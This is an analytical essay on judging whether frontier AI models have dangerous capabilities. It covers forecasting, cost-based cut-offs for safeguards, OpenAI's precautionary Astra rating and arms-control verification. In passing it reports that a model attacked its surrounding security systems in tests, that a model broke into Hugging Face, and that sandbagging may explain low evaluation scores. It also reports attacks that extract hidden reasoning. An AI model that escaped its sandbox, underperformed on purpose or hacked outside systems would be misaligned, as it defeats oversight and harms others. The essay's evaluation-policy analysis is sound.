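There is little evidence for the claim in Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* that his method of that name is "a surprisingly effective, proven process". *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND review of such methods by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found that none of the agencies studied was routinely measuring whether the methods improved its analysis.

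The few older experiments had mixed results. In 2000, a US military college reported two experiments on structured hypothesis testing, which markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. In 2004, the research organisation MITRE found that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only in people without a professional intelligence background. Some academic studies have found that appointing a devil's advocate can make a group more confident in its existing view.

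Artner and colleagues also read a small sample of intelligence reports and found that those written with structured techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the reports were right more often. The techniques may also not explain the difference, since more careful analysts may have been more likely to use them.

*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports a more direct test of analysis of competing hypotheses. Fifty intelligence analysts estimated how likely a person was to belong to each of several groups, using clues with known statistical values, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Some had just learned the method and used it on the task. They were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate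 than those of the analysts who had no special method.

Two simple calculations helped much more. Many analysts had given probabilities that didn't add up to 100%, so the researchers adjusted each analyst's figures until they did, then averaged them across analysts. Together, these steps reduced the average error by 61%.

*The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that trained analysts skipped some of the method's steps, and that the method may have made their judgments less consistent. Both papers describe 50 analysts and a similar kind of task, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated experiments would. The task was also tidier than real intelligence work, where thinking of the right hypothesis may be the hardest part.

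These results make sense if the matrix helps people notice evidence but doesn't help them combine it. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, makes the related objection that Heuer's approach addresses psychological bias but not errors of logic. For AI evaluators, the matrix seems most useful for listing explanations and finding experiments that would distinguish them. Evaluators should then have several people separately estimate the probability of each explanation, make sure that each person's estimates add up to 100%, and average the estimates across people.

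Intelligence agencies also grade their own reports, but the grades are little evidence of accuracy. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, explains that ODNI's reviewers score reports on all of its analytic tradecraft standards except accuracy, because accuracy is so hard to judge. In 1951, British officials reviewed 36 of their past assessments of communist intentions and counted 25 as correct, three as wrong, and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". The count left out the Berlin blockade and the invasion of South Korea, which they had failed to foresee.

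A review of past AI evaluations would have similar problems. A developer's conclusion that a model lacks a capability stays "not yet proved incorrect" until someone gets the model to demonstrate that capability. The review would also leave out any capability that nobody thought to test.

### Expert forecasts

Forecasting is easier to score, because a good forecasting question has a definite answer by a definite date. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), another RAND paper, recommends adding forecasts to existing methods such as scenario planning and red-teaming, rather than replacing those methods. This seems sensible for AI too, since a forecast is only as useful as its question, and a threat model can help evaluators choose the question.

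In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 people with excellent forecasting records, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. With safeguards on models and screening of synthetic DNA orders, it fell back to about 0.4%. Both 0.3% and 0.4% are too low for ODNI's scale, and 1.5% is "remote", so using the scale's phrases would conceal a fivefold increase in the estimated risk.

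Most of the experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. In the laboratory trial that Active Site ran that summer, forecasters expected models to more than double the novices' success rate, but the trial found no improvement on its main endpoint. Experts therefore underestimated how well models would do on a test and overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory, so evaluators can't correct for these errors by adjusting every forecast in the same direction. The overestimate is also a reason to doubt the 1.5% estimate, which depends on how much a model with a high test score would help a real attacker.

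Expertise can cause errors. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis, a veteran CIA analyst, describes a "paradox of expertise". People who know a subject well are good at predicting normal developments, but they have more to unlearn when something unprecedented happens. In October 1973, CIA analysts judged that war between Israel and its neighbours was unlikely, hours after it had begun. Their supervisor later recalled that they had decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign, but when they saw it they waited for a second and then a third, and by the time they saw the third the war was under way.

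Evaluators do the same thing if they respond to each alarming score by deciding that only a harder test would be worrying. To prevent this, they can ask experts before a test to forecast the score and say what they would conclude from it. If the forecasters expected 20% and the model gets 60%, they should find it harder to claim afterwards that the test never meant much. Over many tests, evaluators can also learn whose forecasts to trust. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If a model passes a test, a forecaster who gave this a 90% chance scores 0.01, while one who gave it 20% scores 0.64.

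### Novel systems and interested judges

The answer in the worked example depends heavily on the 20% prior. After a negative result on the better test, a prior of 5% falls to about 2%, while a prior of 50% falls to 24%. Doctors can often base a prior on how common a disease is among similar patients, but evaluators have no comparable records for a new kind of model.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that assessing advanced AI involves a more basic problem than missing frequencies, because nobody can list all the harms that might need a probability. Regulators assessing a new drug, by contrast, know that it might damage the liver and what liver damage looks like. The paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophes and that insurance underwriters separately estimate each one's likelihood and cost. This could produce a longer list of risks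 and might also dispel some implausible fears. But the underwriters would still have no past cases to calculate from, so the list would probably be more reliable than the probabilities.

Evaluators are better placed to choose a prior for a single well-defined capability, because they know how well the model's predecessor did and how quickly scores have been rising. They can't derive a precise prior from this, but they can rule out unreasonable values. They can also publish the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers who disagree with their prior can apply the ratio to their own. For example, a developer might report that a negative result is about a third as likely if the model has the capability as if it doesn't.

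The developer also has an interest in the answer, and it often chooses the prior, the tests and the estimate of how well they work. ODNI requires analysts to be independent of any policy preference. A Department of Energy analyst admitted to the WMD Commission that the department hadn't wanted to say before the war that Iraq was *not* rebuilding its nuclear programme. The department had correctly doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, but it endorsed the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding the programme on even weaker evidence. The commission found no political pressure on analysts, which suggests that an organisation's own caution or confidence can be enough to distort its judgment. A developer with a release date and a rival has stronger incentives than the department had. Staff who don't work on the product could at least set the prior and the detection probability before the results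 come in.

### Experimenting on the system

When evidence is ambiguous, AI evaluators can often get better evidence by rerunning the model with one thing changed, rather than arguing over what they already have.

Evaluators still have to choose an experiment that can distinguish between the hypotheses. In the earlier example, they assigned 76% to inability and 12% each to poor elicitation and sandbagging. Another hundred runs of the same test would barely change these figures, because more failures would be expected under all three hypotheses. Training the model on a few worked examples would be more informative. Suppose its score has a 90% chance of staying low if the model is unable, but only a 20% chance under either alternative. If the score stays low, the probability that the model had the ability all along falls from 24% to about 7%.

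If a model's score rises after it is trained on examples, the training may have taught the model a new skill rather than revealed an old one. Evaluators can check this by giving the same examples to an older model that they are fairly sure lacks the skill. If the older model improves just as much, the examples probably taught the skill. If only the new model improves, it may have had the skill already, or it may learn faster. An attacker who could train the model would benefit either way, but one who could only write prompts would benefit only if the model already had the skill.

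## Deciding and reporting when a capability cannot be ruled out

Suppose evaluators test a model and estimate a 7% chance that it has crossed a capability threshold. The developer still has to decide whether to add the matching safeguards. Whether 7% is high enough to act on depends on how bad it would be to leave out safeguards that were needed, compared with adding ones that weren't.

### The break-even rule

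Call the probability p. If the model hasn't crossed the threshold, safeguards are needless and cost C_false, which includes engineering work, lost sales and the losses of honest users. If the model has crossed it, leaving safeguards off is a miss and costs C_miss. On average, adding safeguards costs (1 − p) × C_false, and leaving them off costs p × C_miss. Adding them is cheaper when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

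p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a dangerous capability would do 20 times as much harm as adding needless safeguards, the developer should act as if the model has crossed the threshold when the probability that it has is above 1/21, or about 5%. At 7%, the developer should therefore add the safeguards, even though the model very probably hasn't crossed the threshold.

Safeguards also cost money when they are needed, and they rarely prevent all of the harm. C_miss is therefore the harm they would have prevented minus what they would have cost. With this substitution, the cut-off becomes the cost of the safeguards divided by the harm they would prevent if the model has the capability. Filters that cost $1 million and would prevent $21 million of harm are worth adding if the probability that the model has the capability is above 5%. If attackers can easily get around the filters,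 and the filters would prevent only $4 million of harm, the cut-off rises to 25%. The higher cut-off doesn't justify releasing the model unprotected, because the developer can also delay the release until it has better filters.

Each safeguard has its own cut-off, the probability that the model is dangerous above which the safeguard is worthwhile. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. Suppose a series of tests uses $5 million of computation, so monitoring adds $1 million, and halting the tests would cost another $20 million. If the model is dangerous, monitoring would prevent $50 million of damage and halting the tests would prevent another $40 million. Monitoring is then worthwhile above a probability of 2%, but halting the tests is worthwhile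 only above 50%. At 7%, the developer should continue the tests with monitoring.

OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to underestimating what the model could do. A developer that waits until it is fairly sure of a capability before adding a cheap safeguard will sometimes make this mistake.

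### How disputed costs move the cut-off

In the earlier example with a 20% prior, a negative result left a 7% chance of the capability if the test was good and a 16% chance if it was weak. Whether either probability is low enough to justify leaving safeguards off depends on how much harm a missed capability could cause.

| Cost of a miss, relative to needless safeguards | Cut-off | Decision at 7% | Decision at 16% |
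|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 17% | Leave off | Leave off |
| 10 times | 9% | Leave off | Add |
| 20 times | 5% | Add | Add |
| 100 times | 1% | Add | Add |

People disagree about how bad missed capabilities and needless safeguards are partly because the two errors harm different people. Suppose a miss does society 20 times as much harm as needless safeguards, and the developer bears all the harm from needless safeguards but only a tenth of the harm from a miss. A developer that counts only its own losses will add safeguards when the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 33%, instead of 5%.

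People can also disagree about how much harm needless safeguards do, especially in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief "defender's window" in which AI gives them an advantage that may not last. If restricting a model leaves flaws unpatched and so does four times as much harm as the developer assumed, the probability of a dangerous capability that justifies safeguards rises from 5% to about 17%. Two people who agree that the probability is 7% could then reach opposite decisions because only one of them counts the defenders' losses.

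The decision also depends on whether the developer can correct a mistake. It can lift a needless restriction within days, but adding a safeguard later may not undo the effects of missing a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that someone can train a second model on a frontier model's answers and reasoning. The second model may learn the dangerous skill without the safeguards. OpenAI tested whether automated attackers could recover the hidden reasoning behind an earlier answer. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. The newer safeguards can't recover anything that an attacker collected before OpenAI introduced them.

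Nobody can defend exact figures for how bad a miss or needless safeguards would be, but a developer can work out the ratio between them at which its decision would change. If the probability that the model has the capability is 7%, that ratio is 0.93/0.07, or about 13. A developer that thinks a miss is more than 13 times as bad as needless safeguards should add them, whether the true ratio is 20 or 200.

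### Precautionary ratings in 2025 and early 2026

Developers have made several such decisions in public. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it called AI Safety Level 3 protections, which included filters for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold that requires these protections, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 without them. In Anthropic's trial of written plans, Opus 4 had given people more uplift than Sonnet 4.

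In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run software for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry anyway. This triggered the safeguards it had been preparing for a model at that level, including monitors that checked conversations for dangerous biology.

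Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI expected its coming models to reach the same level in cybersecurity. Two months later, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI limited some advanced security work to vetted users.

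These ratings came before release, when the developer could still choose its safeguards. Proof would have taken much longer to get. Active Site, for example, published the results of its laboratory trial of mid-2025 models about nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the release of a model rated High. If a model reaches Critical, the framework also requires them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model, so a possible Critical rating can interrupt research as well as sales.

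OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. In early August 2026, expert assessments and a few days of internal tests suggested that its next model, Astra, was a large improvement. On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical capability, and it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model because of cyber concerns.

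| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | It couldn't rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, and arranged outside tests |
| August 18 | The evidence was still preliminary | Kept its largest planned training run on hold after a two-week pause in other training |
| August 28 | The new security requirements were in place | Restarted the large run |
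| September 1 | Astra met the Critical threshold | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release, but limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers |

Between August 7 and September 1, OpenAI gathered better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the answers might have leaked into its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which it couldn't have memorized from its training data.

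Experts also led assessments on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. These successes come close to the ability the threshold describes.

Astra's reported results still don't quite match the relevant part of the threshold, which requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems "without human intervention". OpenAI describes expert-led work on one browser and one operating system, and doesn't explain in its announcement how much the experts helped. It therefore had to judge that Astra's success would extend to many systems without human help. The break-even rule supports that judgment, because the developer doesn't need to be sure if a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm.

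The August decision changed OpenAI's internal work more than the September one, because most of the precautions were already in place when the formal designation came. OpenAI says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Some of those costs and delays were due to the Hugging Face attack, which didn't involve Astra, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of the Critical rating alone.

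OpenAI also had to show that Astra's safeguards were good enough. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). OpenAI therefore also relies on separate filters and account monitoring.

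### The case for and against precautionary ratings

A precautionary rating protects people while the evidence is thin, and it removes an incentive for developers to run poor tests. If developers had to add safeguards only when a capability was proven, they could avoid them by testing badly. Under a precautionary rating, they have to add safeguards unless they can make a good case that the capability is absent, and poor tests weaken that case.

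A mistaken rating can harm defenders, among others. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they might interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI was reporting the two previously unknown flaws in V8 to V8's maintainers, but a security team that restrictions keep from using Astra might not find similar flaws in its own software before an attacker does.

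A precautionary rating can also let a developer stop measuring. Once the developer has assumed that a model is High and paid for the safeguards, it has little commercial reason to run an expensive trial to test that assumption. Nobody then learns whether the safeguards were necessary or how close the model is to the next threshold. Later models are given the same rating, and users may face the restrictions for years because of a few ambiguous tests.

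OpenAI avoided this problem with Astra. It continued testing after August 7 and replaced "cannot rule out" with a positive finding 25 days later. Other developers could commit to follow-up testing in advance by setting a date on which a precautionary rating lapses unless they publish new evidence for or against it. They should keep the safeguards in place until they have reviewed that evidence.

"Cannot rule out" also conveys little by itself, because it is true of a model with a 2% chance of having crossed the threshold and of one with a 60% chance. OpenAI's announcement of August 7 gave no probability. If developers reported a probability and a confidence level, outsiders could apply their own view of the consequences and tell whether a later model was more worrying than an earlier one with the same rating.

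### Safety margins and when to test again

A safety margin is a gap between a model's measured ability and the threshold that allows for test errors and later improvements. Stelling, Murray and colleagues argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that thresholds need these margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The margin has to last until the next test, so it must be larger when models are improving quickly.

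AISI measures progress in cybersecurity by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that models can complete on their own. It first estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and later revised the figure to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than even the faster trend predicted. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, but their results made it unsafe to rely on forecasts based on the old one.

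Suppose the threat model becomes realistic once a model can complete tasks that take an expert 20 hours, and the latest model manages 12-hour tasks. The time until a model reaches 20 hours is the doubling time for task length multiplied by log₂(20/12), which is about 0.74. If task length doubles every eight months, a model will reach the threshold in 5.9 months, and a developer that tests every six months will notice at about the time it happens. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a model will reach the threshold in 3.5 months, and the developer won't find out for another 2.5 months.

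If the faster trend holds and the developer still tests every six months, it would have to act when models reach 8.3-hour tasks. If better tools would double the length of task the model can handle, it would have to act at about 4.1 hours. It could instead keep the original margin and test every three months, which may be cheaper than adding safeguards so early.

A schedule isn't enough, because abilities often arrive all at once with a new model. The first few days of tests on Astra were enough to raise the possibility that it was a level above GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy used two triggers for a new full assessment. One was a fourfold increase in effective computation, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods, and the other was six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Developers should also test again when:

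- they give a model new tools or a much larger computation budget
- they plan to use a new model inside the company, since an internal model can cause harm too
- they change who has access, especially by publishing the weights
- a model does much better on a test than forecasters expected
- an accident or a case of misuse shows an ability that the tests missed

A margin cannot be measured once models complete every task in the test, as nearly happened with AISI's longest cyber tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers be able to change a threshold's metric as well as its value. Developers need the same ability, and should prepare harder tasks in advance.

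### What a report must contain

Outsiders can judge a developer's decision only if they know what the developer tested and how it interpreted the results. The STREAM reporting standard sets out six groups of requirements for what to publish about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

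| Part of the report | What the developer should state | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The threat model, the results that would rule the capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer | Whether a low score is reassuring |
| Test and grading | The number and type of questions, how graders scored them, and how far graders agreed | Whether the model's "correct" answers were correct |
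| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and the prompts and tools | Whether the model failed or refused |
| Model's results | Typical and best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions | Whether luck explains the score |
| Comparison | Human scores and how the developer recruited the people, or another comparison and the reason for it | Whether a score of 60% is high |
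| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it, what would refute it, a forecast for coming models, the time allowed for review, and any notable disagreements | Whether the evidence could have changed the decision |

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as AISI, and publish a statement from that body. This lets the body check sensitive test questions without making them public.

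STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, so a badly designed test with a complete description would still do well. The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

### How published reports and policies measure up

Model reports often omit basic details of method, according to McCaslin and colleagues. For its o3 report, for example, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This probably made the test more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the score unless they know exactly what changed. Other reports give scores only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

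OpenAI's announcement about Astra does fairly well by these standards. OpenAI names the older model it used for comparison, gives the number of flaws in the new benchmark, and explains that the scores come from a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. But it doesn't specify which score would have kept Astra below Critical.

It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of one set of tests, while Astra never did. It doesn't give the number of tests. By the rule for repeated failures, Astra's true rate could be as high as 14% with 20 tests, but only 1.5% with 200. OpenAI left further details of its testing for Astra's system card.

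OpenAI has promised to publish its findings with each release of a frontier model. That promise doesn't cover models the company uses internally but never releases, even though a Critical model can be dangerous during development.

The policies behind these decisions are also vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could fix much of the weakness by adopting practices already in use.

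Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a figure for acceptable risk, outsiders can't tell what cut-off a company is using. Most of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" where a company might have to pause. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

The researchers scored what companies had written, and a company may do more than it promises. But written promises now have legal weight, because a California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. That gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to write frameworks that are hard to violate.

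On August 18, OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, but it apparently hadn't published a new version by early December. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and says a framework for this is still in progress. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra under its new approach. Outsiders can see that OpenAI's practice has changed, but they have no complete set of rules to compare it with.

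*OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July, shortly before the first Astra decision, and divided the team's work among other groups. This might bring evaluators closer to the people who build the models, but it leaves no single team responsible for the worst risks.

OpenAI has since proposed thresholds for the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity tracks general progress, so a threshold based on it could trigger a review before anyone had identified a specific danger. But perplexity doesn't show whether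 a model can attack a network or help someone make a weapon, so developers would still need to test for those abilities.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki admitted perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' progress on this measure, but it calculated the figures with internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

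## Checking a developer's or a state's claims with methods from arms control

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model from the company that sells it, and OpenAI's unverified progress figures are one example of this problem. Governments have long had a similar problem with their rivals' weapons, and their treaties deal with it through a fairly standard sequence of steps.

### From declaration to inspection

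The sequence starts with a declaration. Under nuclear safeguards, a state gives the IAEA an itemised list of the nuclear material at each facility, including its type, quantity, form and location.

The next step is monitoring, which means watching for changes between visits. Cameras and seals do much of the monitoring at nuclear plants, but people sometimes monitor sites too. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left to check that none carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

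In a routine inspection, inspectors visit declared sites and compare what they find with the declaration. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, even if the site was never declared. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Such a demand amounts to a public accusation, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to make one when the suspected state has a powerful patron.

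Managed access is a set of inspection rules that lets inspectors check a claim while the host protects its secrets. At a chemical plant, for example, the host may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers, and limit sample tests to the chemicals listed in the treaty.

An AI developer might similarly declare that its model failed a set of cyber tests. Monitors could keep a record of its training runs, and outside evaluators could routinely rerun the tests. If an employee reported a more capable model that the company hadn't declared, the evaluators could demand to test it. Under managed access, they might run their tests on the company's computers without receiving the weights.

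### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it omits nothing it should include. In 1992, North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors could check whether this was correct by measuring the plutonium. They had to look for signs of plutonium that North Korea hadn't mentioned to check whether it was complete.

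Samples that International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors took from equipment and waste indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions, and American satellite photographs pointed to two hidden waste sites. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had shown that North Korea's declaration of its plutonium was probably incomplete, but they couldn't determine how much was missing.

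This experience and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme led the IAEA to create the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places.

A developer's test results are often easier to check than a state's nuclear declaration, because the developer can give evaluators an exact copy of a model and keep its own. Evaluators can compute a digital fingerprint of the copy and compare it with that of the model in use, but they also need to check the prompts, tools and filters used with that model.

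Checking whether a disclosure is complete is much harder. Suppose a developer runs ten tests and publishes only the seven with reassuring results. An auditor who reruns those seven will find nothing wrong. To discover the other three, the auditor would need the developer's internal records or evidence from someone who worked there. The same is true of a model that the developer uses internally but has never announced.

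### Three inspections or seven

No inspection system finds everything, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963 as an example. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so both sides expected to need some on-site inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven.

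Suppose instruments recorded 100 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors visited a random selection. With three inspections, they would have about a 14% chance of visiting at least one of the tests. With seven, the chance would be about 31%. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but no calculation could show which chance of detection was adequate, because that depended on how much each government feared a secret test and how much it feared spying by the inspectors.

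Daley concludes that both numbers were political judgments rather than technical findings. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so the gap between three and seven wasn't the only obstacle. The treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, the only kind that required such intrusive checks.

Technical evidence still mattered, although it didn't determine how much risk a government should accept. Setting off a nuclear bomb in a large enough underground cavity would muffle the signal, so opponents of a complete test ban could argue that a cheat might escape detection. Supporters replied that digging such a cavity would be difficult and might leave other traces.

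An agreement on AI would raise the same question. Inspectors might have a 70% chance of finding an undeclared training run within a month. A government could reasonably reject those odds if it expects a rival to gain a lasting advantage from one secret model, but accept them if it expects only a brief lead. As with a developer's decision about safeguards, the acceptable probability of detection depends on how much harm a miss would cause.

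### Why missiles were easier to verify than biology

Some technologies make verification difficult whatever the politics. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* explains these differences between technologies with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors need to look. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

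| | Military use is easy to distinguish | Military use is hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with several kinds of verification | Nuclear material: a treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: treaties that rely on national intelligence or limited inspections | Cyber weapons: no treaty. Biology since 1953: a treaty without verification |

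Limits on missiles became easier to verify over time. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities as military missiles, so the Americans wanted to inspect both space and military sites, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had become larger and launched from well-known sites, while the military was putting its missiles in hardened silos. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

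Better spy satellites helped too. But Vaynman and Volpe found that a 1971 American intelligence estimate relied on the growing physical differences between the rockets, which suggests that satellites weren't the whole explanation.

Biology has changed in the opposite direction, becoming part of many civilian industries since the rise of molecular biology in the 1950s. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so inspectors would have to look closely at what a plant does and might learn its owner's trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors, partly because of the technology. Daley notes that later talks on verification also failed because of disputes about export controls and defensive research.

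The nuclear case shows why both variables matter. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so states risk less by admitting inspectors. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they didn't mention wider military risks.

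Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join cyber weapons in the group with the worst prospects for arms control. Their data support this forecast only indirectly, because they deliberately excluded technologies that only improve other weapons or support military operations, as much of AI does. Their theory also concerns rival states, whose inspectors could gather targets for a future war. When a government inspects a company in its own country, the threat is to the company's trade secrets instead.

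One proposal is for states to agree instead on rules of behaviour, such as a ban on certain attacks, and watch for violations. This would require less access to secret systems, but states could respond to a violation only after it had caused damage.

### The hidden Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which was outwardly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. An inspector at one of its sites would have seen laboratories and fermenters that could have been used to make vaccines.

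In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist who had considered this explanation plausible, took a team to the city in 1992. They found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility, which contaminated meat couldn't explain.

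Western governments learned about the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme largely from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts restricted what they could see and denied that the programme existed. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

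The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and it took an accident and a defector to expose the Soviet Union's secret weapons program. Routine inspections might have made the program harder to hide, but the 1991 visits to Soviet facilities suggest that inspectors would have struggled to prove anything from the equipment alone. AI developers' computers are no easier to interpret, since the same cluster can train a medical model or one that attacks networks. Protecting employees who report concealed work is therefore an important part of verification.

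### Lessons from other treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In treaties between two states, 95% of the mechanisms relied on the parties inspecting each other, and 4.9% relied on inspectors from an international organisation. In treaties with more members, 47.4% relied on international inspectors. International organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras that run all the time, at eight or nine times the rate of states inspecting each other.

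They see this as a strong precedent for an international AI inspectorate. The difference is certainly large, but over half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties still didn't use international inspectors. Several mechanisms in one treaty also come from the same negotiation, so, like related test tasks, they provide less evidence than the same number from separate treaties.

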